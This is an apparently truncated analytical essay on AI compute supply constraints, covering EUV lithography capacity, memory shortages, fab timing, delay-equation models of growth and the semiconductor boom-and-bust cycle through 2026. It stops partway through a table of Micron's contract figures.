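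Patel's production figures already look too low. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Both increases together would bring capacity to about 110 a year, two years before Patel thought it possible. By October the company was considering about a dozen more, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters report. Patel had also argued that ASML's suppliers, especially the mirror maker Zeiss, would be hard to expand, but ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that they were not the limiting factor.

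Faster production changes Patel's total little. Starting from 275 machines and adding 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 through 2030 gives 755 machines, enough for about 215 gigawatts of chips a year. Adding 122 a year from 2028 instead of 110 raises this to about 225 gigawatts. The difference is small because output depends on all the machines in use, and each year's production is a small part of them.

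Patel was also right that a shortage was coming, and it came sooner than expected. In April, Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck. In October, he said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML can expand as planned in its existing buildings, but the first phase of the Eindhoven campus it began building in September will not open until 2029.

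A shortage of machines need not cause an immediate shortage of chips. TSMC, ASML's top customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to hold back its expansion. Its orders may be near the front of the queue, leaving memory makers and newcomers to wait. Or customers may have asked for more machines than they could install before their new buildings are ready, though ASML now demands large down payments, which makes frivolous orders less likely. Patel's date of 2028 or 2029 is plausible on the evidence so far, but nobody has shown that lithography already limits AI chip production.

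Some of Patel's simplifications also make the ceiling too low. The calculation holds each machine's speed constant, although ASML keeps making its machines faster. ASML calls upgrades to installed machines "the easiest and fastest way" for customers to increase output. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned €300 million more than it had expected from servicing and upgrading machines, because customers wanted to get more out of the ones they had. If upgrades made 275 machines 20% faster, that would add as much capacity as 55 new machines, most of a year's production. The 65 machines also exclude a newer type of EUV machine, which Intel has begun using for volume production, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

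By contrast, the newest memory processes need more EUV passes per wafer, so the same machines produce fewer wafers. Patel expects 3D DRAM, a later design that stacks memory cells vertically, to reverse this, but not before the end of the decade.

Money is a minor obstacle by comparison. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion by Patel's figures, while a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion. AI companies could pay several times the current price for the machines without adding much to the cost of a data centre, but it is hard to turn the extra money into machines quickly.

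If lithography does become the limit on AI chip supply, it will slow growth without stopping it. Under ASML's July plans, the number of lithography machines in use would grow by about 21% in 2029 and 17% in 2030. Upgrading machines or switching them from other uses to AI chips would increase production further, and newer chips should also do more computing per gigawatt.

### What softens a shortage

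The fastest way to ease a shortage is to divert parts from other products. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs, but the same area of wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. By Patel's figures, an iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of memory, so the HBM in one B300 uses as much wafer area as the memory in 72 to 96 iPhones.

AI companies can win this contest because they pay more and sign longer contracts. Patel estimated in March that the cost of the memory in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. Patel also expected yearly phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027. The drop in phone sales in 2026 now looks about half as large as Patel predicted. The market researcher IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027, as Android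 Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

Cheap phones are worst affected. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Some of the missing phones will still be made but will sell for more, and cheap phones contain relatively little memory, so the drop frees less memory for AI than one might expect from the shipment figures.

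Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older 7-nanometre lines, which can work without EUV machines, as Patel's interviewer proposed. On one common measure, Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as the 7-nanometre A100. Patel replied that this comparison understates the loss in performance, because large models run on many chips at once and slow down whenever data move between them. When running two Chinese models at the same response speed, Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about 20 times as much work as its earlier Hopper chips.

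However, Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the 20-fold gain came mostly from better design and networking. Engineers could bring some of that gain to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel partly accepts this and thinks companies might use the older lines if they get desperate enough. The chips would still need HBM, so older lines would help with a shortage of logic or EUV machines but not with the present shortage of memory.

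Designers could instead replace HBM with ordinary DRAM, which would give them up to four times as much memory from each wafer but would supply data much more slowly. One stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes, at best a twentieth as much. The processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Patel thinks AI companies could already cut prices four- or fivefold by running models at half speed on existing chips, and that they don't because customers prefer fast answers. If the shortage got worse, customers might accept slower answers, especially for work that can run overnight.

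Nvidia's inventory could cover a delayed shipment, but not the year or more until a new memory fab opens. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of stock at cost in January 2026, of which Epoch AI attributes 70–80% to AI chips. That equals a little over three months of Nvidia's component spending at the time. Much of the stock was unfinished products, which Nvidia could not run down without interrupting production. The finished goods included around 700,000 H200s that it probably hoped to sell in China.

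### Why moving limits are unlikely to cause steps

Much as in the earlier example where packaging expands first, TSMC is adding packaging capacity while new memory fabs are still under construction. Memory makers are filling the gap by adding capacity inside existing plants and diverting DRAM from consumer products. Without that extra memory, chip output could stay flat until the new fabs open and then jump.

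Memory makers will eventually run out of capacity to divert from other products to AI. IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders already take about half of available memory capacity. If AI companies took the other half, their supply would roughly double, enough for about a year of growth at the HBM market's 2025 rate. They will not get all of it, because phones, PCs and cars will still need memory. Growth in AI chip output could therefore slow in 2027, before the new fabs contribute much, and pick up in 2028 or 2029 if several memory makers open plants at about the same time.

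Such a slowdown and recovery would be a wave, not a step, unless the recovery were very large. The earlier test for a step requires the fastest year's growth factor to be at least four times the slowest year's. Suppose the shortage kept chip output in 2026 at the previous year's level. The installed stock would still grow by two thirds, as calculated earlier. To pass the test, the stock would then have to grow almost sevenfold in a single year, which would require about 14 times the previous year's output of computing power. TSMC's packaging capacity grew only 2.6-fold in 2024, the fastest of the three years with figures, and ASML plans to increase its output of machines by 30% a year. Even if memory became plentiful, packaging, logic or lithography would keep output from rising nearly that fast.

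## Working out whether delays produce steps or only slower growth

The capacity that firms order today arrives years later. A simple equation shows that if the same part stays scarce throughout, this delay on its own slows growth but does not produce lasting steps, because any waves it starts soon fade.

### The delayed-growth equation

Let K(t) be the world's chipmaking capacity at time t, and let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the lead time in years. Suppose each unit of capacity earns enough for its owners to order s new units a year. Firms ordered the plants that open today τ years ago, when capacity was only K(t − τ). Capacity therefore grows at the rate

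K′(t) = sK(t − τ).

Steady growth at a rate g means that K(t) = e^(gt). On such a path, capacity τ years ago was today's capacity multiplied by e^(−gτ), so the equation holds when

g = s·e^(−gτ).

As g rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the two are equal at exactly one growth rate. The table gives that rate for s = 1, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Because g compounds continuously, growth over a year is e^g − 1.

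| Lead time | g | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 172% | 8 months |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 76% | 15 months |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 53% | 20 months |
| 4 years | 0.30 | 35% | 28 months |

The two-year row is easy to check. At 53% growth, capacity two years ago was 43% of today's. New plants therefore open at a yearly rate of 43% of today's capacity, which compounds to 53% over the year. If half of all orders took two years and half took four, annual growth would settle at about 43%, between the rates in the two rows.

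The equation also has solutions in which capacity swings above and below the smooth path. These swings fade because each pass through the delay spreads a jump in capacity over a longer period. Suppose 50 extra units open on a single day. With s = 1, they lead to extra orders at a rate of 50 units a year. Two years later, those orders arrive as a gradual rise in capacity, and the orders that follow from it are more gradual still.

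This holds for every possible wave. A wavy solution has a complex growth rate, a + bi, where a sets how fast the swings grow and b how often they repeat. Putting this rate into the equation gives √(a² + b²) = s·e^(−aτ). If a were at least as large as g, the right side would be no larger than g, but the left side would be larger than g because b is not zero. So a must be smaller than g, which means the smooth path grows faster than any wave.

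With a two-year lead time, the most persistent wave repeats every 2.8 years and loses about 90% of its height relative to the trend in each cycle. With a four-year lead time, it repeats every 5.4 years and loses about 84%. Longer delays make the waves last longer, but the waves still fade.

The equation can understate growth because it sets orders in proportion to the capacity firms already have, whereas TSMC orders on its forecast of demand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, the company intends to expand its capacity for 2-nanometre chips and their close successor by 70% a year through 2028. To do that with a two-year lead time, it has to order about 1.5 times its present capacity every year, compared with about half if plants opened as soon as it ordered them. Good forecasts can therefore cancel the slowdown, but a long delay means that firms must place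 larger orders on the strength of each forecast. Bad forecasts can start waves of over- and under-investment, which this equation leaves out.

### After a sudden surge of orders

A takeoff might begin with a jump in demand for chips, so the period before growth reaches a steady rate matters. The table follows two cases with a two-year lead time. In one, capacity is flat at 100 until each unit suddenly starts to generate orders for one new unit a year. In the other, capacity is already growing 53% a year when firms double their orders.

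| Year after the surge | Capacity if flat before | Growth factor if flat before | Growth factor if growing before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 200 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 300 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 450 | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 700 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| 7 | 1,067 | 1.52 | 1.81 |

The surge changes nothing for two years, because the plants that open in that time are ones firms had already ordered. Growth then jumps in the third year and settles almost at once, at about 1.53 a year in one case and 1.82 in the other. There is no second burst, and the fastest year is only twice the slowest, though someone who saw only the first three years after a standstill would think a stepwise takeoff had begun.

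A much stronger surge doesn't change this. If each unit of capacity brought in orders for ten new units a year, which no chipmaker could afford, the yearly growth factors after a standstill would be 1, 1, 11, 1.9, 3.9 and 3.0. After the huge burst in the third year, the next peak in growth is only about twice the lull before it, and capacity nearly doubles even during that lull. Growth would come in repeated steps only if some outside cause kept producing surges of orders.

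### Many fabs opening on different dates

The equation assumes that firms can add any amount of capacity, but in practice they add whole fabs, which are large. Suppose capacity starts at 100 units and grows 30% in a year through six fabs of 5 units each. If one fab opens every two months, as in the year before, and each takes a year to ramp up, six are always ramping up. The table compares this with six fabs that all open at full output on the last day of the year.

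| Capacity after | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered openings, year-long ramps | 107.5 | 115 | 122.5 | 130 |
| All six on the last day, no ramp | 100 | 100 | 100 | 130 |

Even opening all six fabs on the same date doesn't change the yearly figures, because capacity grows by a factor of 1.3 on both paths. A gradual ramp in output also smooths out much of the step on its own. If all six fabs opened on 1 January and their output climbed evenly through the year, capacity would follow exactly the same line as with staggered openings.

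Steps would appear in the yearly figures only if fab openings bunched together over several years. Suppose capacity grows by an average of 30% a year. If three years' worth of fabs opened at once, capacity would be flat for two years and then grow 2.2-fold, which is a wave by the earlier test. A fourfold jump would require every fab in the industry to open in the same year, with more than five years between rounds. Faster average growth would shorten that interval, to a little over two and a half years at 70% a year.

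Such bunching is unlikely because so many fabs are planned or under construction. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) cites a count by SEMI, a chip industry trade association, of nearly 89 such fabs for 2026–2030, or about one every three weeks. If the opening dates fell at random, a typical year would have between 14 and 22 openings. With average growth of 30% and plants of equal size, yearly growth would mostly stay between 23% and 37%.

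The plants are also spread around the world. SEMI (2025) expected 18 fab projects to start in 2025: four in the Americas, four in Japan, three in China, three in Europe and the Middle East combined, and four across Taiwan, Korea and Southeast Asia. Permits, labour shortages and changes of plan differ from place to place, which makes the opening dates vary more. Construction of TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, for example, stalled, and the plan changed from 7-nanometre-class production to processes as advanced as 3-nanometre.

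SEMI's counts overstate the smoothing for AI because they include fabs that will never make AI processors or their memory. TSMC's own projects are a stricter test. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said in September that the company has about 25 current projects, compared with five or six a year in the past (Taipei Times, 2026). Tom's Hardware gives a narrower count of nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. (A phase is one section of a large fab site, and the nine include conversions of older lines.) With nine equal phases a year at random dates and average growth of 30%, yearly growth would mostly stay between 20% and 40%.

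One phase is also small compared with existing capacity. TSMC plans to start 2-nanometre production at five phases in the process's first year. Tom's Hardware infers that these could process about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, or 18,000 each. I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028* puts the world's capacity for advanced processes at 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026, so an average phase is 1.6% of the total. For a customer that needs 2-nanometre chips, one phase is a fifth of TSMC's supply in that first year, so capacity for a new process initially grows in much larger proportional steps than the industry's total.

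The combined capacity of all plants is forecast to grow in a nearly straight line. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) covers fabs that use 12-inch wafers, the size used for AI chips. It forecasts that capacity will grow 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029, while growth in equipment spending varies between 12% and 31%. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), which also counts fabs with smaller wafers, forecasts that total capacity will grow 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Actual growth is usually less smooth than forecasts because events such as earthquakes and project cancellations are hard to predict. Even so, capacity would stop growing only if most of the 150 future plants and lines on SEMI's list were delayed at the same time.

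New fabs have supplied only part of the recent growth in AI chips. TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI processors in 2026 as in 2022, a rise of about 82% a year, while SEMI expects advanced capacity worldwide to grow 14% a year. AI companies made up much of the difference by taking a larger share of existing production lines. That share can grow continuously, regardless of when new fabs open.

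### From chip output to the installed stock

When chip output jumps, the installed stock grows faster but doesn't jump, because the new chips are added to all the old ones. Suppose companies have 100 units of compute and chipmakers deliver 60 a year. After three months the stock is 115. If yearly output had doubled to 120 at the start of that period, the stock would be 130, or 13% more. After a full year it would be 220 instead of 160, a substantial difference that built up gradually.

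A jump in chip sales changes the total stock more when that stock amounts to only a few quarters of sales. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, up from 16 million three months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If sales had then doubled from 4 million to 8 million a quarter, the total after the next quarter would have been 28 million instead of 24 million, or 17% higher.

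The biggest surge on record shows the same pattern. Nvidia's sales of AI computing power rose 2.3-fold between the first and second quarters of 2023, from the equivalent of about 92,000 H100s to 212,000, by Epoch AI's estimates. The total that Nvidia had sold since the start of 2022 grew 59% in that second quarter. It would have grown 25% if sales had stayed level. Over all of 2023, this total grew about fivefold, which overstates the growth of the stock because the estimates leave out chips sold before 2022. Even so, that growth factor is only 1.7 times the one for 2025, when the world's stock tripled.

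A more recent jump was even smaller relative to the stock of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the doubling of Broadcom's TPU shipments mentioned earlier took them to the equivalent of 2 million H100s a quarter. The extra million was about a twentieth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

### The labs' growing share

The leading AI developers have another buffer, because they use less than half of the world's AI compute. If the supply of new chips slowed, they could keep adding compute for a while by renting or buying chips that others use now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five labs was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

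| Lab | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five labs add up to 6.1 million chips. If chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, 16 million were running worldwide, and the five labs used 38% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of that worldwide total. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the five labs used about half.

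Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this buffer could run out. If the two leading labs started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their own every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled every year, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. If all five labs quadrupled their compute every year from a starting share of 38%, they would need every AI chip in the world by about the middle of 2029. The buffer would run out sooner than that because other users will not give up all their chips.

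The buffer can also cover a short interruption in growth. If chip output stayed at its 2025 level for a year, the world's stock would still grow by two thirds, as calculated earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic could quadruple their compute that year by raising their joint share of the stock from 18% to 44%. To quadruple it again in a second year of level output, they would need an impossible 126%. For all five labs to quadruple their compute in the first year, their joint share would have to rise from 38% to 92%, so the buffer protects the five much less than it protects OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

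Taking a larger share is expensive, and contracts can slow it down. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so the chips stay with it for several years. Other customers' long contracts likewise keep chips from the labs. But labs can overcome this by paying enough. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and the deal required no new chips. Such competition probably helped raise the price of renting AI chips by about 30% in 2026.

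Once the buffer is gone, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment in AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Epoch AI doesn't expect compute growth to stop suddenly, because even level spending would keep adding chips to the stock. A drop from fourfold to threefold growth would be a slowdown with no second burst. But the labs would be more vulnerable to a bad year in chip production, because they could no longer make up for it by taking chips from someone else.

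### What would bring the steps back

Steps become possible again if very few plants supply all the new capacity. To quadruple total capacity by itself, a new plant would need three times the capacity of all existing plants combined. The world's chip industry is far too big for that, but a country that could not import AI chips and was building its first advanced fab might see such a jump in its own supply.

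Steps could also return if each lab's progress depended on one giant cluster. If Epoch AI's projections are right, the record for the largest single data centre meets the earlier test for steps. The record rose 4.7-fold between mid-February 2025 and mid-February 2026, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 470,000. The projections show no new record between July 2026 and October 2027, so more than a year passes without growth. By January 2028 the projected record is the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, 3.4 times the level a year before. Growth therefore comes in two bursts with a flat stretch between them, and the growth factor over the fastest twelve months is 4.7 times that over the slowest.

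Total capacity keeps growing during that flat stretch because other sites are still expanding. Epoch AI's dataset lists 12 sites that OpenAI uses or plans to use, some of them shared with Microsoft, so a delay at one would hold back only part of OpenAI's compute. A lab could also link several campuses for training runs that need more chips than any one site has. Developers have done this, but it is still uncommon and has been on a smaller scale than the largest clusters.

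A common start date is the condition that deserves most attention. TSMC's fabs share standard recipes and machine settings, so engineers can apply an improvement from one fab to all the others. Tom's Hardware points out that ramping five phases at once also protects supply if contamination or an earthquake stops one of them. A flaw in the shared process could still delay all five, and fixing it would then release their output together. Across the industry, common start dates are more likely to come from rival firms investing in the same year, as described earlier.

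## Checking the model against the chip industry's past cycles

The history of the silicon cycle is the best available test of how far long build times can disrupt supply. Rival chipmakers have often invested in the same year and then opened too many plants at once. Chip sales have fallen by as much as a third in a single year. The supply of AI compute still grew quickly through the last two slumps, but AI is now such a large customer that the next slump may affect it.

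### From shortage to glut

A cycle starts when demand outgrows capacity. Nobody can build a fab quickly, so prices rise. Buyers who fear running short hoard chips and order the same part from several suppliers, meaning to cancel whatever they don't need. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* explains that the extra orders make demand look much larger than it is, because chipmakers are at the back of the supply chain and cannot see final sales clearly. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told the site that chip executives' real visibility of demand was "precisely zero".

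High prices make all the chipmakers profitable at once, so they all order new plants. The plants take years to build, and prices stay high in the meantime, so firms keep ordering more. When the plants finally open, chips become easy to get again. Buyers cancel their duplicate orders and use up their stocks, so orders fall below consumption just as capacity peaks. An idle plant costs almost as much to own as a busy one, so firms keep producing even at very low prices, but they cancel their next plants. Demand keeps growing, and a few years later it exceeds capacity because nobody has been adding any.

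In the 1920s, economists described the same pattern among pig farmers. Farmers bred more pigs when pork was expensive, and the price fell when all the pigs reached the market together. Pigs take about a year to breed and fatten, and the American hog cycle lasted about four years. Cattle take longer to raise, and their cycle lasts about ten years.

### The delayed-correction equation

Let x be the gap between capacity and its long-run trend, as a percentage of the trend, so that x is negative in a shortage. Each year firms order enough plants to correct a fraction β of the gap they see, but the plants open only after a lead time of τ years:

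x′(t) = −βx(t − τ).

Here extra capacity brings fewer orders and the waves can grow, whereas in the earlier delayed-growth equation it brought more orders and the waves always faded relative to the trend.

Suppose the lead time is two years, β is 0.5, and capacity has been 20% below trend for the past two years, so firms have ordered 10 points of new capacity each year. These plants open over the next two years and close the gap. But capacity is still short while they are opening, so firms keep ordering, and the later plants push capacity to 10% above trend by the end of year four. The next shortage is deepest in year nine, at just under 5%.

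Firms could avoid the glut by subtracting the plants already on order from the gap. In the example they would have stopped after ordering 20 points. A company can easily do this for its own plants, but it has to guess how many of its rivals' announced plants will open, and when.

The product βτ determines what happens.

| βτ | Behaviour of the gap | Length of a cycle | Height of each wave compared with the last |
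|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 | Closes smoothly | No cycle | No waves |
| 0.5 | Fading waves | 8.2 lead times | Under 1% |
| 1 | Fading waves | 4.7 lead times | 22% |
| 1.57 | Steady waves | 4 lead times | 100% |
| 2 | Growing waves | 3.8 lead times | 190% |

The exact thresholds are 1/e and π/2. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives them for β = 1, and *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (Ohira and Ohira, 2022) gives the formula for cycle length. The upper threshold can be checked with x = cos(βt), whose rate of change is −β·sin(βt). Under the equation, this must equal −β·cos(βt − βτ), which it does when βτ = π/2. A full cycle then takes 2π/β years, or exactly four lead times.

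These results assume that every plant has the same lead time. If lead times instead follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few long ones, waves appear once β times the average delay exceeds 0.25, a lower threshold than with identical lead times, but they fade at any value of β. Real lead times vary less than an exponential distribution implies, but any variation helps keep the waves from growing, much as scattered opening dates smooth supply.

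The economist Michał Kalecki published an early model of this kind in 1935 to explain business cycles in general. He put the average delay between ordering and receiving equipment at 0.6 years and obtained a ten-year cycle, or nearly 17 lead times. The cycle is so long because investment in Kalecki's model also raises profits, which encourages more investment. The rule of four lead times therefore holds only if firms respond to the capacity gap alone.

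### Four slumps since 2000

The table gives the four largest falls in chip sales since 2000, with SEMI's figures for the area of raw silicon that wafer makers shipped to chipmakers.

| Period | All chip sales | Memory sales | All other chip sales | Silicon area shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2001 | −32% | −50% | −26% | −29% |
| 2007 to 2009 | −11% | −23% | −8% | −23% |
| 2018 to 2019 | −12% | −33% | −2% | −7% |
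| 2022 to 2023 | −8% | −29% | −2% | −14% |

Memory accounts for most of the last two slumps. One maker's memory chips can largely replace another's, so a small surplus drives down the price for everyone. But designers order logic chips for particular products and cannot easily switch suppliers. Logic sales fell only about 3% in 2019 and rose about 1% in 2023. Memory also recovers faster. In its spring forecast, WSTS (2024), which compiles the industry's sales figures, expected memory sales to grow by 76.8% in 2024 and logic sales by 10.7%.

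The slumps came 8, 10 and 4 years apart, which is too irregular to fit any single lead time. Memory sales fell more often, with declines starting in 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2022. If a cycle lasts four to five lead times, this spacing implies a lead time of less than a year, far too short for a new fab. That is closer to the time a memory maker needs to restart idle lines or add machines to an existing building. So the ordinary memory cycle probably comes from adjustments inside existing fabs and swings in demand for phones, PCs and servers.

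The waves in total sales showed no sign of growing before the present boom. Each slump also had outside causes, such as the dot-com crash in 2001, the financial crisis in 2008 and the end of the pandemic's electronics boom in 2022. The record looks most like that of a system whose waves would fade without new shocks to restart them.

The area of silicon shipped fell in every slump, so the slumps were not just falls in price. In 2009 and 2023 it fell by more than sales did. Some of the drop came from chipmakers using up stocks of raw wafers, so their output fell by less than silicon shipments did. Memory makers also fit more data on each wafer every year. In 2019, DRAM revenue fell about 37% and the average price fell about 47%, so customers bought nearly a fifth more memory than the year before.

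### AI compute during the slumps

The slumps of 2001 and 2009 came before companies trained AI on large clusters of chips, so only the last two slumps provide evidence about the effect on AI. Training runs kept growing during both. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took more than a hundred times as much computing as GPT-2, from 2019. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about twice as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

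The contrast is sharpest in 2023, when TSMC shipped about a fifth fewer wafers than in 2022 while new AI computing capacity per quarter grew roughly sixfold. AI chips needed so few wafers that the general slump hardly affected them. Even in 2024, they made up less than 0.2% of the wafers that chipmakers started but brought in about 20% of chip revenue, according to estimates by the analyst Ben Bajarin cited by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia could multiply its sales without waiting for new fabs, and idle production lines probably made that easier.

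Cheaper memory lowers the price of AI compute only slightly. Nvidia sells its chips for roughly four times what they cost to make. If memory is 63% of component costs, as it was in late 2025, halving its price would make a chip about 8% cheaper, even if Nvidia passed on the whole saving. By comparison, Patel says Nvidia's chips become three to four times as powerful every two years, while their price rises by 50% to 100%.

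A shortage of finished AI chips has a much larger effect. Patel's figures suggest that an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 if newer chips were plentiful. Instead, some AI labs have signed two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour.

AI may be less well protected in the next slump than it was in 2023, when weak demand for phones and PCs left capacity free for AI. The market research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that AI data centres would account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030. The next slump could begin with AI companies cutting their orders.

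### The cycle that began in 2022

The present shortage began with a glut. South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit* reports that SK Hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 and made a then-record 7 trillion won a year later. Because of the slump, memory makers did not start new fabs.

They were then slow to start again. According to Patel, analysts could see by 2024 that AI models able to reason at length would need far more memory. Memory prices took about a year to reflect this, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. Construction takes two more years, so the total delay is more than three years. In the worked example, raising τ from 2 to 3.4 years would raise βτ from 1 to 1.7, enough to turn fading waves into growing ones.

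By 2026 the shortage had produced an unprecedented boom. Memory sales in the second quarter were 305% higher than a year earlier and logic sales were 45% higher, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026). WSTS expects full-year memory sales to reach $1.02 trillion, about 4.4 times their 2025 level, according to 凤凰网's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元* (2026). Micron's gross margin was 87% in its latest quarter, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

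Most of this growth comes from higher prices. In April, Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue to rise 2.9-fold in 2026, with prices up 125% for DRAM and 234% for NAND, the memory used for storage. If DRAM made up about two thirds of memory revenue in 2025, price rises alone would increase revenue 2.6-fold. The quantity sold would then rise by only about 12%.

Forecasters underestimated the boom. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) forecast sales of just under $1 trillion for all chips. A year later WSTS expected $1.8 trillion for 2026 and, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026), another 44% growth in 2027. Firms ordering fabs have to predict demand two or three years further ahead than that first forecast did.

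Chipmakers are now ordering at the same time, as they did in earlier booms. Micron plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, with most of the increase going into new buildings (鲍, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*). SEMI expects worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment to reach a record $229 billion in 2028. Many of the new plants should open between 2027 and 2029.

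### The case for a glut

Jim Handy, a veteran memory analyst, expects the current memory boom to end as earlier ones did. He argues, as Lee (2026) reports in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, that memory makers based today's output on two-year-old demand forecasts that were too low. Handy thinks prices will eventually return to their 2024 level. If past cycles are a guide, gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters.

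Handy worries more about demand than about new plants. Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI invest roughly 40% of their revenue, which makes sense only if demand for AI keeps growing quickly. If they cut back when new plants are opening, supply would rise while demand fell.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ widely. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects it to ease considerably in 2027 and says the market may shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). By July some investors feared a surplus by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Samsung, however, expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron sees no point at which supply and demand will balance, even counting the industry's planned clean rooms. Both companies were persuading customers to sign long contracts,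 which gave them a reason to stress the shortage.

As a rough check, the equation with a two-year lead time and βτ of 1 gives about 2.7 years from the worst of a shortage back to the trend. If the shortage is worst in 2027, the glut would start between late 2029 and late 2030, a little later than Sigmaintell's date. A three-year lead time, with βτ still at 1, would delay the glut by another 16 months.

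Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell by about a third in the three months to 20 November 2026, although Samsung had just reported the world's highest quarterly operating profit. Lee reports that the fall made investors doubt whether the AI investment boom would last. Falling share prices don't close fabs, and record profits let the memory makers pay for much of their expansion themselves. The companies that buy AI chips are more exposed to a loss of confidence because some depend on investors and lenders to fund their expansion.

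A loss of confidence can be brief. Patel says suppliers refused for about four months to sign new deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. Shares in its cloud providers Oracle and CoreWeave fell sharply. OpenAI then announced that it had raised $110 billion, and the suppliers became willing to sign deals again. Confidence may be harder to restore if many borrowers get into financial trouble at the same time.

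Even a lasting cut in spending would affect AI compute only after a delay. The four largest cloud companies planned to invest about $600 billion in 2026, but some of that was for data centres due in 2027 and deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. The companies could cut their later projects first and still install the chips they had already bought.

### Contracts and prepayments

The best argument that this cycle will be milder is that customers have promised to keep buying. Memory makers have placed up to 70% of their capacity under agreements lasting three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung has signed five-year agreements with five large data-centre customers and was completing talks with five more in July.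 Samsung was still moving towards its target of 60–70% at the time, and TrendForce put the long-term share of its contracts at about 40%.

Micron's contracts set binding volumes and are mostly "take-or-pay", so customers pay even if they don't want the chips. Customers who walk away lose their deposits, according to Fortune (2026). *Samsung earnings call*, a post on the blog aaig, reports that Samsung's agreements include large advance payments and minimum prices, even for ordinary memory. These terms should discourage double ordering, because customers now lose money on duplicate orders.

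Micron has published the most detail.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
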